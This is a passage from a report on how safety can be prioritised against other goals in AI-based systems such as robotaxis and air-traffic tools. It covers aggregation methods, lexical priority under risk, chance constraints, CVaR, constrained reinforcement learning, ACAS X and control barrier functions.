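Mattioli and colleagues instead criticise the weighted sum for treating the criteria as independent. But a clear explanation may be worth a lot when the software is safe and very little when it is not. They recommend considering the Choquet integral, which generalises the weighted sum by giving a weight to every combination of criteria as well as to each criterion.

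To calculate it for System X, start with the level that all three criteria reach, which is 0.4, and multiply it by the weight of all three together, which is always 1. Performance and explainability both continue up to 0.9, so multiply that extra 0.5 by the weight of the pair. Performance alone continues to 0.95, so multiply the last 0.05 by its own weight of 0.3:

*0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × (weight of the pair) + 0.05 × 0.3.*

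If the pair's weight is 0.5, the sum of its two separate weights, System X scores 0.665, as before. If the hospital instead gives good performance and good explanations without safety a combined weight of only 0.3, System X drops to 0.565. System Y stays at 0.65 because safety is its highest score, so the pair never appears in its calculation. System Y now wins, even though the individual weights are the same.

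The Choquet integral makes it harder for high scores elsewhere to compensate for poor safety, but doesn't rule it out. A third system with a safety score of 0.55 and perfect scores on everything else would get 0.685 and beat System Y, whereas a minimum safety score of 0.6 would exclude it. The hospital could also give no weight to any combination of criteria that leaves out safety. No system's total could then exceed its safety score, but if all the candidates were dangerous, the method would still rank one of them first.

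It also requires stakeholders to choose many weights, six for three criteria and 1,022 for ten. Considering interactions only between pairs of criteria reduces the 1,022 to about 55, but few people have firm opinions about that many weights.

A minimum score has its own weakness, because it depends on how the hospital converts harm to the common scale. Suppose System X makes 6 harmful recommendations per 10,000 patients and System Y makes 2. If the hospital gives a score of 0 to any system that makes 10 or more, X scores 0.4 and Y scores 0.8. If it gives a score of 0 only at 20 or more, X scores 0.7 and Y scores 0.9. X then passes the minimum of 0.6 and wins the weighted sum by 0.815 to 0.70, although it is no safer than before. The hospital should therefore set a limit on the number of harmful recommendations itself, rather than on the score.

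In 2023, Mattioli and colleagues called the aggregation step "work in progress", and their worked examples cover the measures instead. *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) uses a branch of mathematics that replaces addition with taking the larger or smaller of two numbers. Taking the smaller number prevents a high score from making up for a low one, so this could be another way to limit compensation.

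### Thresholds before balancing

People who propose balancing safety against other values usually still set a minimum level of safety that cannot be traded away. PRAISE lets only "tolerable" residual risk into the justice module, so a team should never have to discuss how much fairness would make up for an intolerable risk of death. McDermid and colleagues compare their thresholds to those of ALARP. Even the simplest fix for the compensation problem is to set a minimum safety score.

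This makes the view closer to the ones that start from limits than its name suggests. Most of what it adds applies above the safety floor, where a company may count losses of privacy or autonomy as well as its own costs, and the people who bear those losses take part in the decision. The view also sets floors for the other values. I think counting those losses is an improvement, but the additional floors are riskier. With enough of them, as in the city with three fleets, there may be no option that meets them all, and the view has no rule for which floor to relax.

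Porter and colleagues also ask whether the tables should include the people who mine the minerals for a robotaxi's batteries and chips, or those who will live with its environmental effects in the future. Leaving them out makes the exercise manageable, but it can also make a harmful product look acceptable. Safety engineers have a similar problem when they decide which hazards to include, though their list is usually much shorter.

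### Trials of the approach

In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues in the York group worked with staff from Ufonia to apply PRAISE to Ufonia's product Dora, an automated voice agent that holds clinical conversations with patients. The team had not expected one of the interim findings, that Dora could create risks for frontline clinicians, including a loss of their autonomy. A conventional safety case might easily have missed this because it would concentrate on patients. The finding is evidence that the modules help people notice problems, but it doesn't show much about whether the balancing step resolves them well.

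*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes a more recent trial from aviation. The framework rates a design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in each of ten areas, including safety, security, liability, efficiency and environmental sustainability. A single "unacceptable" sends the design back for changes, so efficiency can't make up for a failure on safety. Too many "tolerable" ratings also send it back, unless strengths elsewhere make up for them, but the framework doesn't specify how many is too many.

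They illustrated the framework with a prototype that advises air traffic controllers at Alicante airport in Spain on the order in which aircraft should use its single runway. The assessment covered seven of the ten areas and drew on workshops, interviews and eight simulator sessions with controllers. By the later design stage, safety looked at least tolerable, but responsibility and liability might still have been unacceptable, partly because a controller who followed bad advice from the software could be legally liable for the result. The prototype therefore needed more work before anyone tested it in a real control tower.

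The trial also turned up a conflict that the framework is meant to handle. Controllers found the software rather cautious and sometimes inefficient, and one suggestion was to adapt its advice to each controller's style. Stroeve and colleagues point out that this could make the software less useful as a safety net and increase the controllers' legal risk. It could also complicate training and teamwork, since controllers would be working to different levels of risk. The framework made these side effects visible, but the designers still had to decide what to do about them.

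Stroeve and colleagues say empirical validation was not feasible with a prototype at this stage, and they have not compared their results with those of other methods. Other recent work is less advanced. Ladj and Boussif (2025), in *Towards AI trustworthiness assessment framework for railway applications*, do preliminary work on extending railway risk assessment to attributes such as fairness and transparency. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, start from the BIG argument to consider general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings, and focus on existing methods and open problems.

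Porter and colleagues listed in advance three criteria for PRAISE's success: teams can use it in practice, it brings up issues that other methods miss, and it leads to concrete changes that make the outcome fairer. The Dora study provides some evidence on the first two. None of the criteria would show whether the procedure gives consistent answers. Researchers could test that by giving the same three fleets and tables to several separate groups of residents and seeing how often the groups chose the same fleet.

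## How strict the priority of safety can be: strict order, limit or weight

People who hold any of the four views usually accept a minimum level of safety that other goals may not reduce, but they still have to express that priority in a form software can follow. A designer can rank safety strictly above everything else, set a limit on risk and pursue other goals within it, or give injuries a large but finite weight. The choice matters most when outcomes are uncertain, as they always are for a robotaxi.

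### Strict order when nothing is certain

A lexicographic order with safety on top has already slowed the robotaxi to 5 mph at the junction with the parked van, and it would slow the car further, since the risk would presumably be slightly lower at 4 mph. The rule requires giving up any amount of time, comfort or money for the smallest cut in risk. Taken literally, it keeps the car in the depot, because no way of driving has zero risk.

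Philosophers know this structure as lexical priority: one consideration outranks another however much of the lesser one is at stake. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what such a view should tell someone who only might be about to violate the higher consideration. Take the rule "never injure a cyclist to save time". Huemer's argument leaves three ways to apply it:

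- The rule applies whenever the probability of injury is above zero. The car can then never move.
- The rule applies only when injury is certain. Almost nothing is certain in advance, so the rule never affects the driving.
- The rule applies above some threshold probability. Below the threshold, a large enough benefit can justify the risk.

Only the threshold looks usable, but it can permit each of two acts while forbidding them together. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. If it is always wrong to kill someone who means no harm, and the threshold is a 5% chance that he means none, a rescuer may shoot when the chance is 4%. If there is a second skier on another slope, also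 with a 4% chance of innocence, the rescuer may shoot either one, whatever happens to the other. But shooting both carries a 7.8% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is over the threshold, so the rescuer may not shoot both.

Huemer thinks the obvious fix, applying the threshold to whole sequences of acts, fails once the sequences get long. Even if a court system convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, it would almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials. If each jury has to count the risks that other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises towards certainty as trials accumulate. If each jury counts only its own risks, the standard can differ between juries. With a 5% threshold, one jury could convict at 95% certainty, while another that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would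 need 99%.

These results are awkward for a theory of what each person ought to do. They are less awkward for a robotaxi company, which makes all of its fleet's decisions and can keep a single total of the risk. The company can accept either of two risks but not both, just as a household can afford either of two holidays but not both. Deciding what the total should cover is harder, and Huemer's example of the juries shows how much that choice matters.

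Huemer's own solution is to drop strict priority. If certainly injuring a cyclist counts as *W* against an action, then a probability *p* of injuring one counts as *p × W*. This requires no threshold, and risks add up without paradox. But it also means a large enough benefit can outweigh any injury, which the defenders of strict priority wanted to rule out.

### Can a strict order ignore tiny risks?

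Several philosophers have tried to rescue strict priority. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that it can give satisfactory guidance with the right tools from decision theory. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, builds on this work. (This is Martin Smith, not the Michael Smith who wrote with Jackson.)

Smith starts with a mistake that a programmer could easily make, giving a death an infinite penalty. Suppose a doctor has to choose among three drugs that all cure a fatal disease. The first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance, and the third a tiny chance. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so the three drugs score the same and the doctor may pick any of them.

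Smith proposes giving each option two scores, one for deaths and one for headaches, and comparing headaches only when the options tie on deaths. This ranks the drugs correctly. But anyone who follows this rule still can't drive to a pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend, because the drive has some chance of killing somebody. Smith therefore lets people ignore *de minimis* risks, those below a very low threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 5 million and the drive carries a risk of 1 in 10 million, that risk counts as zero, so the options tie on deaths and are compared on headaches.

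The difficulty with ignoring very unlikely outcomes is that a modeller can split a risk into outcomes that are each unlikely enough to ignore. Smith imagines 10 million identical pills, 10 of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. Someone who gives a friend a pill at random has a 1 in a million chance of poisoning them, which is too high to ignore. But if the modeller lists each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million and is ignored. If the modeller also lists each painkiller separately, all 10 million outcomes are ignored and none are left to use in the calculation.

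Safety engineers are also tempted to ignore improbable outcomes. A hazard log could list "hits a cyclist at a junction" once, or separately for each junction, weather condition and type of bicycle. If engineers can dismiss any entry with a probability below one in a million, the longer list makes the car look safer without changing it. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) examines the general strategy of ignoring improbable outcomes, which appeals to defenders of absolutist moral theories because it lets those theories give guidance under risk.

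Smith proposes choosing which risks to ignore by how abnormal they are rather than how improbable. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short trip by a sober driver in a working car would need one, such as brake failure perhaps. Drawing one particular pill at random from the pile would not. Splitting an outcome into more specific ones makes each less probable but no more abnormal, so it no longer gives a reason to ignore the risk.

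In the robotaxi example, this account sensibly forbids the designers to ignore the cyclist behind the van, because a cyclist there needs no explanation. It is less helpful with learned components. If a pedestrian detector misses one person in a million for no reason that anyone can identify, the miss is like the pill, rare but not abnormal. The designers could not ignore such misses however rare they were, and the strict order would again keep the car in the depot. If the designers instead said that every miss has an explanation somewhere in the network's weights, every miss would count as abnormal and they could ignore them all.

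Another complaint about thresholds is that they look arbitrary, for example by allowing a 27% chance of breaking a promise but forbidding a 28% chance. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* derives a threshold from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one. It is hard to see why anyone would choose a dominated option. Tarsney applies this to someone who may have promised to help a friend paint a house but would rather go to a football match. If keeping a promise outranks any pleasure, painting dominates the match exactly when the chance of having promised is at least 50%.

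This shows that a threshold need not be arbitrary, but 50% is far too high for safety engineering, because dominance alone would not rule out a 49% chance of breaking an absolute rule. Tarsney also describes Yoaav Isaacs's suggestion that a person may take a morally risky option only if they know it will not break the rule, but a developer can rarely claim to know that about a car's next million crossings.

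Another reply is to apply absolute rules only to intended harm. Nobody intends a robotaxi to hit a cyclist, so such a rule would leave almost all of road safety to be weighed against other goals.

### Limits on the probability of harm

Engineers mostly use the threshold and accept its oddities. They write it as a chance constraint,

*P(harm) ≤ ε,*

where ε (epsilon) is the highest probability of harm that they will tolerate. With ε at 2 in a million crossings, the robotaxi may drive at 15 mph but not at 25, and it gains nothing by slowing to 5.

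The skier problem returns in a more practical form, because the constraint has to apply to some unit of activity. Suppose each decision the car makes has to stay within one in a million. A trip with 1,000 such decisions, each right at the limit and independent of the others, carries a probability of harm of

*1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009995,*

or about one in a thousand. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each cross 100 junctions a day makes a million crossings a day. If every crossing just meets the limit, the fleet harms somebody about once a day, and no single decision has broken the rule.

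Designers can instead set the limit for the whole trip. At one in a million per trip, the 1,000 decisions average one in a billion each, and the car may divide this risk unevenly, with perhaps half of it at the junction with the blocked view. But the right behaviour at a junction then depends on what happened earlier in the trip. Like Huemer's second jury, a car that has had to make a risky merge must drive the rest of the trip more carefully than an identical car beside it. If the limit covers the whole fleet, a company that doubles its fleet has to halve the risk of each crossing. That seems reasonable, although a small competitor on the same street could then legally drive less safely.

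Regulators often limit the risk to each person, as HSE does with its yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk of death for members of the public. Huemer gives a counterexample to any limit on individual risk. A soldier can end a just war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a limit of 10% per person, the soldier has to choose the city, because each resident of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed.

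The road version is less extreme but has the same structure. A technology that gives each of a million residents a risk of 1 in 11,000 a year stays within the individual limit, yet kills about 90 of them every year. The limit would rule out a technology that endangers only one person, a maintenance contractor's neighbour, if that person's risk were 1 in 9,000 a year. The British scheme avoids this problem because the duty to keep reducing risk still applies below the limit. A chance constraint alone includes no such duty, so it needs a limit on total risk as well as on each person's risk.

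### Limits on the worst outcomes

A chance constraint also treats a bruise and a death alike if both count as harm. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, make this point about methods that verify only the probability of staying safe. Their alternative, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is roughly the average cost over the worst cases. The designer chooses what share α (alpha) of cases to count as the worst. For a random cost *Y*, the definition is

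*CVaR = the minimum over s of [ s + (1/α) × E(max(Y − s, 0)) ],*

where *E* is the expected value. When α is 1, all cases count and CVaR is the plain average. As α shrinks, CVaR approaches the worst possible outcome.

In an example with invented numbers, engineers simulate 10,000 runs for each of three robotaxi designs. They assign a penalty of 1 to a minor collision and 50 to a severe one.

| | Minor collisions | Severe collisions | Probability of harm | Average cost | CVaR, worst 1% of runs |
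|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design X | 100 | 0 | 1% | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| Design Y | 90 | 10 | 1% | 0.059 | 5.9 |
| Design Z | 590 | 0 | 5.9% | 0.059 | 1.0 |

A chance constraint can't distinguish X from Y, and a limit on average cost can't distinguish Y from Z. A CVaR limit of 2 rejects Y and accepts both of the others. Accepting Z may be wrong, since it has almost six times as many collisions as X, and a developer might well want a chance constraint too. The figure of 50 is also a weight, because anyone who limits CVaR must first decide how many minor collisions are as bad as a severe one.

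CVaR handles accumulating risks better than a chance constraint does. Suppose a trip has two independent stages, each with a 0.9% chance of a crash that costs 100. Under a 1% limit on the probability of a crash, each stage passes but the whole trip, at 1.8%, fails. The CVaR for the worst 1% is already 90 for each stage, because nine tenths of those cases are crashes, and about 101 for the trip. CVaR therefore counts the crash even when its probability is just below the limit. Chapman and colleagues note that the CVaR of a total is never more than the sum of the CVaRs of its parts, so engineers who add up the stages may overestimate the risk of a trip but won't underestimate it.

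Under this measure, the best plan at the start of a trip can stop being the best partway through, which matters for a car that plans ahead. Suppose there is an even chance of fog on the route, and the limit applies to the average loss in the worst half of cases. In clear weather the loss is 0. In fog the car can take a detour with a certain loss of 3, or carry on with an even chance of a loss of 0 or 5. Before the car leaves the depot, the foggy trips are the worst half of cases. Carrying on in fog has an average loss of 2.5, less than the detour's 3, so the best plan is to carry on. Once the car is in the fog, the worst half of the remaining cases is the loss of 5, so the detour looks better.

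Chapman and colleagues call such problems time-inconsistent. One response is to commit to the original plan, and another is to treat the problem as a game against one's future self. An engineer who commits to the plan has to defend a car that, in the fog, does something that is no longer the best choice by its own measure of risk.

Time inconsistency also makes CVaR hard to compute, because the standard method of working backwards from the end of the trip no longer applies directly. Chapman and colleagues instead use an upper bound on the risk that is easier to calculate. Any starting state whose upper bound is within the limit must meet the limit, but the method may reject some other states that meet it too. They demonstrate the method on a temperature system and a stormwater system, both much simpler than traffic.

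*Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from largely the same group, shows that a chance constraint is a special case of a CVaR limit. The two are equivalent when α is 1, any violation counts as a cost of 1, and the limit is ε. The group also applies its limit to the worst moment of a whole run instead of to each time step separately. In the group's comparison, an older approach that penalises variable outcomes could lower both the average cost and the spread of costs without making the worst cases as mild as possible.

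All this requires information about rare events. If the worst cases occur in one run in 10,000, a million simulated runs yield only about 100 of them, and those are likely to be the unusual situations that a simulator reproduces least accurately.

### Limits on average cost

When a system learns by trial and error, its designers most often limit an average. The usual framework is the Markov decision process, a model of a system that moves between states. At each step it takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second running total, the cost, and a limit *d*:

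*maximise E(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)*
*subject to E(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …) ≤ d.*

Here *r* is the reward and *c* is the cost at each step, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. For the robotaxi, the reward might be progress along the route and the cost some measure of danger.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020) train a simulated car this way to keep in its lane and to cross a junction with other vehicles. One neural network chooses actions, a second estimates future reward, and a third estimates future risk. Human experts design the risk signal, which usually jumps to a large value when the car enters an unsafe state. Each training update must keep the predicted risk below the limit and be small enough that the estimates remain roughly valid.

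Sometimes no update is acceptable, for instance because the car is already in a dangerous position. Wen and colleagues run several copies of the car in parallel and improve the policy using only the copies that found an acceptable update. If none did, the algorithm ignores the reward for that step and only reduces the risk.

They call the limit a hard constraint, but class their method as approximately, not strictly, safe. The limit applies to *expected* risk. In this report's terms, it is a hard limit on average risk and does not limit the risk of any particular drive.

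Algorithms often handle the limit by turning it into a penalty. The Lagrangian form, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, is

*reward − λ × (cost − d),*

where λ (lambda) is the price of a unit of cost. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest score at the current price. It raises the price if that policy exceeds the limit and lowers it if the policy has cost to spare. The limit and the weight then look like two descriptions of the same thing, and for many problems they are. The exceptions are important for safety.

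### A limit that no weight can reproduce

Suppose a robotaxi company has three driving policies. Policy A has a cost of 0 and a reward of 4, B has a cost of 1 and a reward of 5, and C has a cost of 2 and a reward of 10. The limit on cost is 1.

If the company has to pick a single policy, the limit rules out C, and B beats A by 5 to 4. Now suppose the company uses a penalty instead and subtracts λ for each unit of cost:

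| Penalty weight λ | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | C |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | C |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | A and C tie |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | A |

The choice switches from C to A at a weight of 3. Policy B beats A only at weights below 1 and beats C only at weights above 5, so no weight selects B, even though it is Pareto-optimal among the three and is the policy that the limit selects.

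This happens because C gives so much reward for its cost. If the company tosses a fair coin before each run and uses A for heads and C for tails, the average cost is 1 and the average reward is 7. The mixture meets the limit exactly, and its reward is 2 higher than B's. With a Lagrange multiplier of 3, A and C both score 7 under the Lagrangian method, which equals the mixture's average reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, the mixture is the correct answer because the limit applies to the average, even though half of the runs have a cost of 2, twice the limit.

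A developer can run into this by accident. An algorithm that starts with a safety weight of 2 will choose C, which is over the limit, so it will raise the weight. Just above 3 it switches to A, which is well under the limit, so it lowers the weight again. The average over training may look fine, but the developers release only one version of the software, which could be A or C depending on when they stop training. Real policies have many adjustable parameters and usually choose actions with some randomness, so the jump may be much smaller than in this example. The possibility of a jump is still a good reason to test the version that will go on the road rather than rely on a training curve.

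In a safety case, the claim that the mixture "meets the cost limit of 1" is true but incomplete unless the case also specifies what the average covers. If the company tosses the coin before every trip, each passenger faces the same risk before the toss. If half of the cars always use C, or if all cars use C in one half of the city, the average is the same, but some people are always exposed to twice the limit. The group limits that Koopman and Widen want would rule out dividing the city this way, but might not rule out the coin toss.

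Testing also changes, because an inspector who watches one run sees a cost of 0 or 2, never the claimed average of 1. The inspector needs about 400 runs to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, even if A and C each behave perfectly consistently. After a crash, an investigator needs to know how the coin landed, so the car has to record it. The American courts that Koopman and Widen describe judge the particular crash, so it would be no defence that another car had driven unusually carefully that day.

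The company could instead apply the limit to every run. This rules out policy C, even if a coin flip decides when to use it, and makes B the best choice. The stricter limit lowers the average reward by 2 units. A CVaR limit is between these two limits in strictness. If the average over the worst half of runs may not exceed 1, the even mixture fails, because its worst half consists entirely of C. The company may still use C in a quarter of its runs and A in the rest, for an average reward of 5.5.

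### The case for weights: ACAS X

Aviation, an industry that takes safety seriously, has built a collision-avoidance system around weights, even though they look like the weakest way to protect safety. With weights, a good score on another goal can compensate for a bad score on safety, and the last example shows that weights cannot produce some acceptable policies.

Large airliners carry equipment that tells the pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote the logic of the established system, TCAS II, by hand as a long set of rules and thresholds. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, modelled the encounter as a Markov decision process and used a computer to calculate the best advice. The state includes the aircraft's relative height, how fast each is climbing or descending, and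 how soon they will be close together. The model assigns a very large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and small penalties to alerting the pilots, strengthening an instruction, or reversing it from "climb" to "descend".

The computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest and stores a table of the expected penalty for each possible instruction in each state. In flight, the system estimates its current state and looks up the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

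In an invented example, a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. If an alert now would cut the probability of a near collision from 0.5% to 0.1%, the expected penalty is 0.011 with the alert and 0.005 without it, so the system stays silent. If the penalty for an alert is 0.001 instead, the expected penalty is 0.002 with the alert and still 0.005 without it, so the system alerts. The real calculation also includes the option of waiting a second and alerting then. Waiting is often better, since most aircraft that might collide turn out not to.

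Strict priority for safety would work badly here because almost any nearby aircraft adds something to the probability of a collision, so the system would issue instructions all the time. Part of the harm from unnecessary alerts is to safety itself, since pilots who get them often are likely to trust them less, and each needless climb or descent may bring the aircraft closer to another one.

The designers of ACAS X set its costs by trial and error. They chose some costs, generated the table, and ran it through very large numbers of simulated encounters based on radar recordings of real traffic. Then they looked at the results that pilots, controllers and regulators care about, such as the rate of near collisions, the number of alerts and how often instructions reversed. If a result was unsatisfactory, they changed the costs and repeated the process. A ratio of 100 to 1 is therefore not a moral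 claim that 100 needless alerts are as bad as a near collision, which few people would accept. In such simulations, ACAS X had a lower risk of near collision than TCAS II and also alerted less often, so the designers didn't have to trade one improvement for the other, at least compared with the old system.

The weights in ACAS X serve more as tuning settings than as a statement of values. The people who accept the system judge its measured behaviour and can set limits on it. This avoids much of the compensation problem, since a table that reduced alerts by allowing more collisions would fail the comparison with TCAS II.

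The jump from C to A is also less of a danger in a system like this. The table covers a huge number of states, and a small change in a cost alters the advice in only a few of them, so designers can move towards fewer alerts in small steps. Jumps are more likely when the options are few and far apart, as when a company decides whether to fit a second sensor.

The approach depends on conditions that ACAS X meets unusually well. It has only a handful of possible instructions, an encounter is over in about a minute, and engineers have good statistics on how aircraft move. A robotaxi on a city street meets none of these conditions. The ACAS X table also stays fixed once it is finished, whereas each new version of a robotaxi's learned software may respond differently to the same weights.

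### Thresholded orders

A middle course keeps the strict order but stops counting improvements in safety beyond a chosen level. In a thresholded lexicographic order, every option that reaches the safety threshold ties on safety, and the next goal decides among them. In symbols, the designer replaces an option's risk with

*max(risk, threshold)*

and then ranks the options in strict order. Applied to the junction, with a threshold of 2 injuries per million crossings, it gives this:

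| Approach | Injuries per million | Risk as the order counts it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creep at 5 mph | 1 | 2 | 13.6 s |
| Steady 15 mph | 2 | 2 | 4.5 s |
| Repeated braking and speeding up | 3 | 3 | 8.0 s |
| Steady 25 mph | 20 | 20 | 2.7 s |

The two safest approaches tie on safety, so the thresholded order picks 15 mph, which takes less time. A chance constraint at the same level would pick the same option. The two methods differ when no option meets the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a constraint leaves the car without an acceptable option, whereas the thresholded order falls back on the least risky one, 5 mph. A moving car needs this fallback because it has to do something. In a design review the fallback is a drawback, because the least bad option ranks first and may look approved. A developer who uses the thresholded order should record separately whether the chosen option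 met the threshold.

The order is still sensitive near the threshold. If the threshold is lowered from 2 to 1.9, the car goes back to 5 mph and spends nine more seconds per crossing. A 5% error in the estimated risk could have the same effect.

When a threshold applies to a sequence of decisions, the system must also keep track of the risk it has already taken, as in the skier problem. Suppose a trip has ten junctions, the car can take each one slowly at no risk or quickly at a risk of 1 unit, and the threshold for the trip is 1. At the first junction, the car plans to go quickly there and slowly at the other nine, for a total risk of 1. If it counts only the risk still to come, it can make the same plan at each later junction, and it ends up taking all ten quickly, for a total risk of 10.

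A strict order is hard to compute with most optimisation software, which works on a single score. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) cites the known result that no single score can represent a strict order over two continuous quantities. Even a large weight on collisions will fail for some comparisons. If a weight of 10,000 ranks one pair of options correctly, another pair with a smaller difference in collision risk, or a larger one in comfort, will need a weight of a million.

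The usual alternative is to optimise the most important goal first, then the next one without making the first any worse, and so on. Penlington and colleagues point out that this is short-sighted. While the software optimises the top goal, it ignores the others, so it may settle on a solution from which it can't reach a better one.

Penlington and colleagues' method starts with a weighted sum of all the goals and gradually shrinks the weights of the less important ones towards zero. The lower a goal's priority, the faster its weight shrinks. Comfort and progress can therefore influence the search early on, but by the end only the strict order matters. In a simulated driving task, the method did better than optimising one goal at a time. Mathematically, the search is guaranteed only to approach points where small changes no longer improve the top goal, and these need not be the best points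 overall. The guarantee also assumes that the goals vary smoothly, and they note that collision avoidance has to be approximated to fit this assumption.

A rulebook is a ranked list of rules, each scored by how badly the car violates it. Rulebooks don't use thresholds as such, but many of their rules behave as if they did. A car that obeys a rule scores zero, so all speeds below a speed limit tie, and the car can choose among them for other reasons. A rulebook can therefore give a designer most of what a thresholded order offers, as long as the car can fully obey the top rule. It can fully obey "Do not exceed 15 mph", but not "Minimise the probability of injury". If the designer puts the second rule at the top, the car will again creep up to the junction at 5 mph or slower.

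## Whether safety limits hold when the system has learned components

A designer who has chosen between a strict order, a limit and a weight still has to make the software follow that choice. In hand-written code, an engineer can point to the line that compares the car's speed with 15 mph, but a neural network that steers and brakes has no such line. Developers can put the limit outside the network, in ordinary code that checks each action before the car takes it, or they can train the network to keep to the limit. An outside check can come with a mathematical proof, but the proof relies on a model of the road that may be wrong.

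### A filter between the network and the brakes

Many outside checks use a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the system is safe and falls to zero at the edge of safety. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed but slows down behind slower traffic.

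Suppose a car is following another along a motorway. The gap is *D* metres, the car's own speed is *v* and the speed of the car in front is *u*, both in metres per second. The safety rule is a headway of 1.8 seconds, which matches the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h. The filter then works like this:

1. The engineers define a safe set. The car is in it when *h = D − 1.8v* is zero or more.
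2. They add a condition that keeps the car in the set: *h* may not fall faster than *αh* per second, where α (alpha) is a positive number they choose. The nearer the car is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge *h* may not fall at all.
3. The controller proposes an acceleration. A small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, finds the permitted acceleration that differs least from the proposal.

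The gap changes by *u − v* each second, so the condition works out as

*acceleration ≤ [(u − v) + α(D − 1.8v)] ÷ 1.8.*

If the gap is 50 metres, the car is doing 25 m/s (56 mph) and the car in front is doing 20 m/s, the car has 5 metres to spare. With α at 0.5, the limit is (−5 + 2.5) ÷ 1.8, or about −1.4 m/s², so the car has to brake whatever the controller proposes. With α at 2, the limit is (−5 + 10) ÷ 1.8, or about +2.8 m/s², so the car may still accelerate briskly.

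The condition tightens as the gap closes, so this is less reckless than it sounds. If the controller is set only to hold 25 m/s, the filter with α at 2 does nothing for half a second, until the gap is 47.5 metres. It then brakes at up to 1.7 m/s². Under both settings, the car slows towards 20 m/s as the gap closes to about 36 metres, and it never breaks the headway rule. In the model, α affects only how late and how hard the car brakes.

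Ames and colleagues also give the car a target speed and require the difference between its actual and target speeds to shrink at a set rate. Behind a slow car, this condition conflicts with the headway condition. They therefore add slack to the speed condition, with a penalty for using it, but allow none in the headway condition. This makes headway a hard constraint and speed a soft one, so the car may not close the required gap however large the penalty on slack. In their simulation, a car with a target speed of 22 m/s started 150 metres behind one travelling at 10 m/s. It reached its target speed when it had room, slowed to the other car's speed when it did not, and kept the required headway throughout.

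The filter needs only the proposed acceleration, not how it was computed, so a neural network can supply it. *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023) applies such a filter to a controller that stabilises traffic flow but isn't necessarily safe on its own.

### Braking limits and other omissions

The simple formula assumes that the car can brake as hard as the filter requires. Suppose another car, also doing 25 m/s, cuts in 30 metres ahead, leaving a gap 15 metres shorter than required. With α at 0.5, the filter requires braking at 4.2 m/s², which is hard but possible. With α at 2, it requires 16.7 m/s², about twice what tyres can achieve on a dry road. If the program includes a realistic limit on braking, it has no solution at that moment and the proof no longer applies.

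The first simulation by Ames and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, since the car exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking. They then built the braking limits of both cars into the safe set. The new set contains only situations from which the car can keep its 1.8-second headway even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. Their formula gives these gaps for the example above (*g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s²):

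| Braking assumed | Own car | Car in front | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | Unlimited | Not considered | 45 m |
| Gentle braking by both | 0.25 *g* | 0.25 *g* | 50 m |
| Emergency stop by the car in front | 0.25 *g* | 0.8 *g* | 106 m |
| Both on ice | 0.1 *g* | 0.1 *g* | 116 m |

The same 50-metre gap is comfortable in the first row, just enough in the second and less than half of what the car needs in the others. The formula assumes that the car reacts instantly. A delay of half a second would add 12.5 metres to the distance needed in each of the last three rows.

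These larger gaps are safer but invite other drivers to cut in. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) tries to make the method less cautious, also using cruise control as its example. Finding and combining safe sets is a harder problem. Ames and colleagues worked out theirs by hand, one for cruise control and one for keeping a car within 0.9 metres of the middle of its lane. They left open how to calculate such sets for systems in general and how to combine even these two, and a robotaxi at a junction must satisfy many more limits at once.

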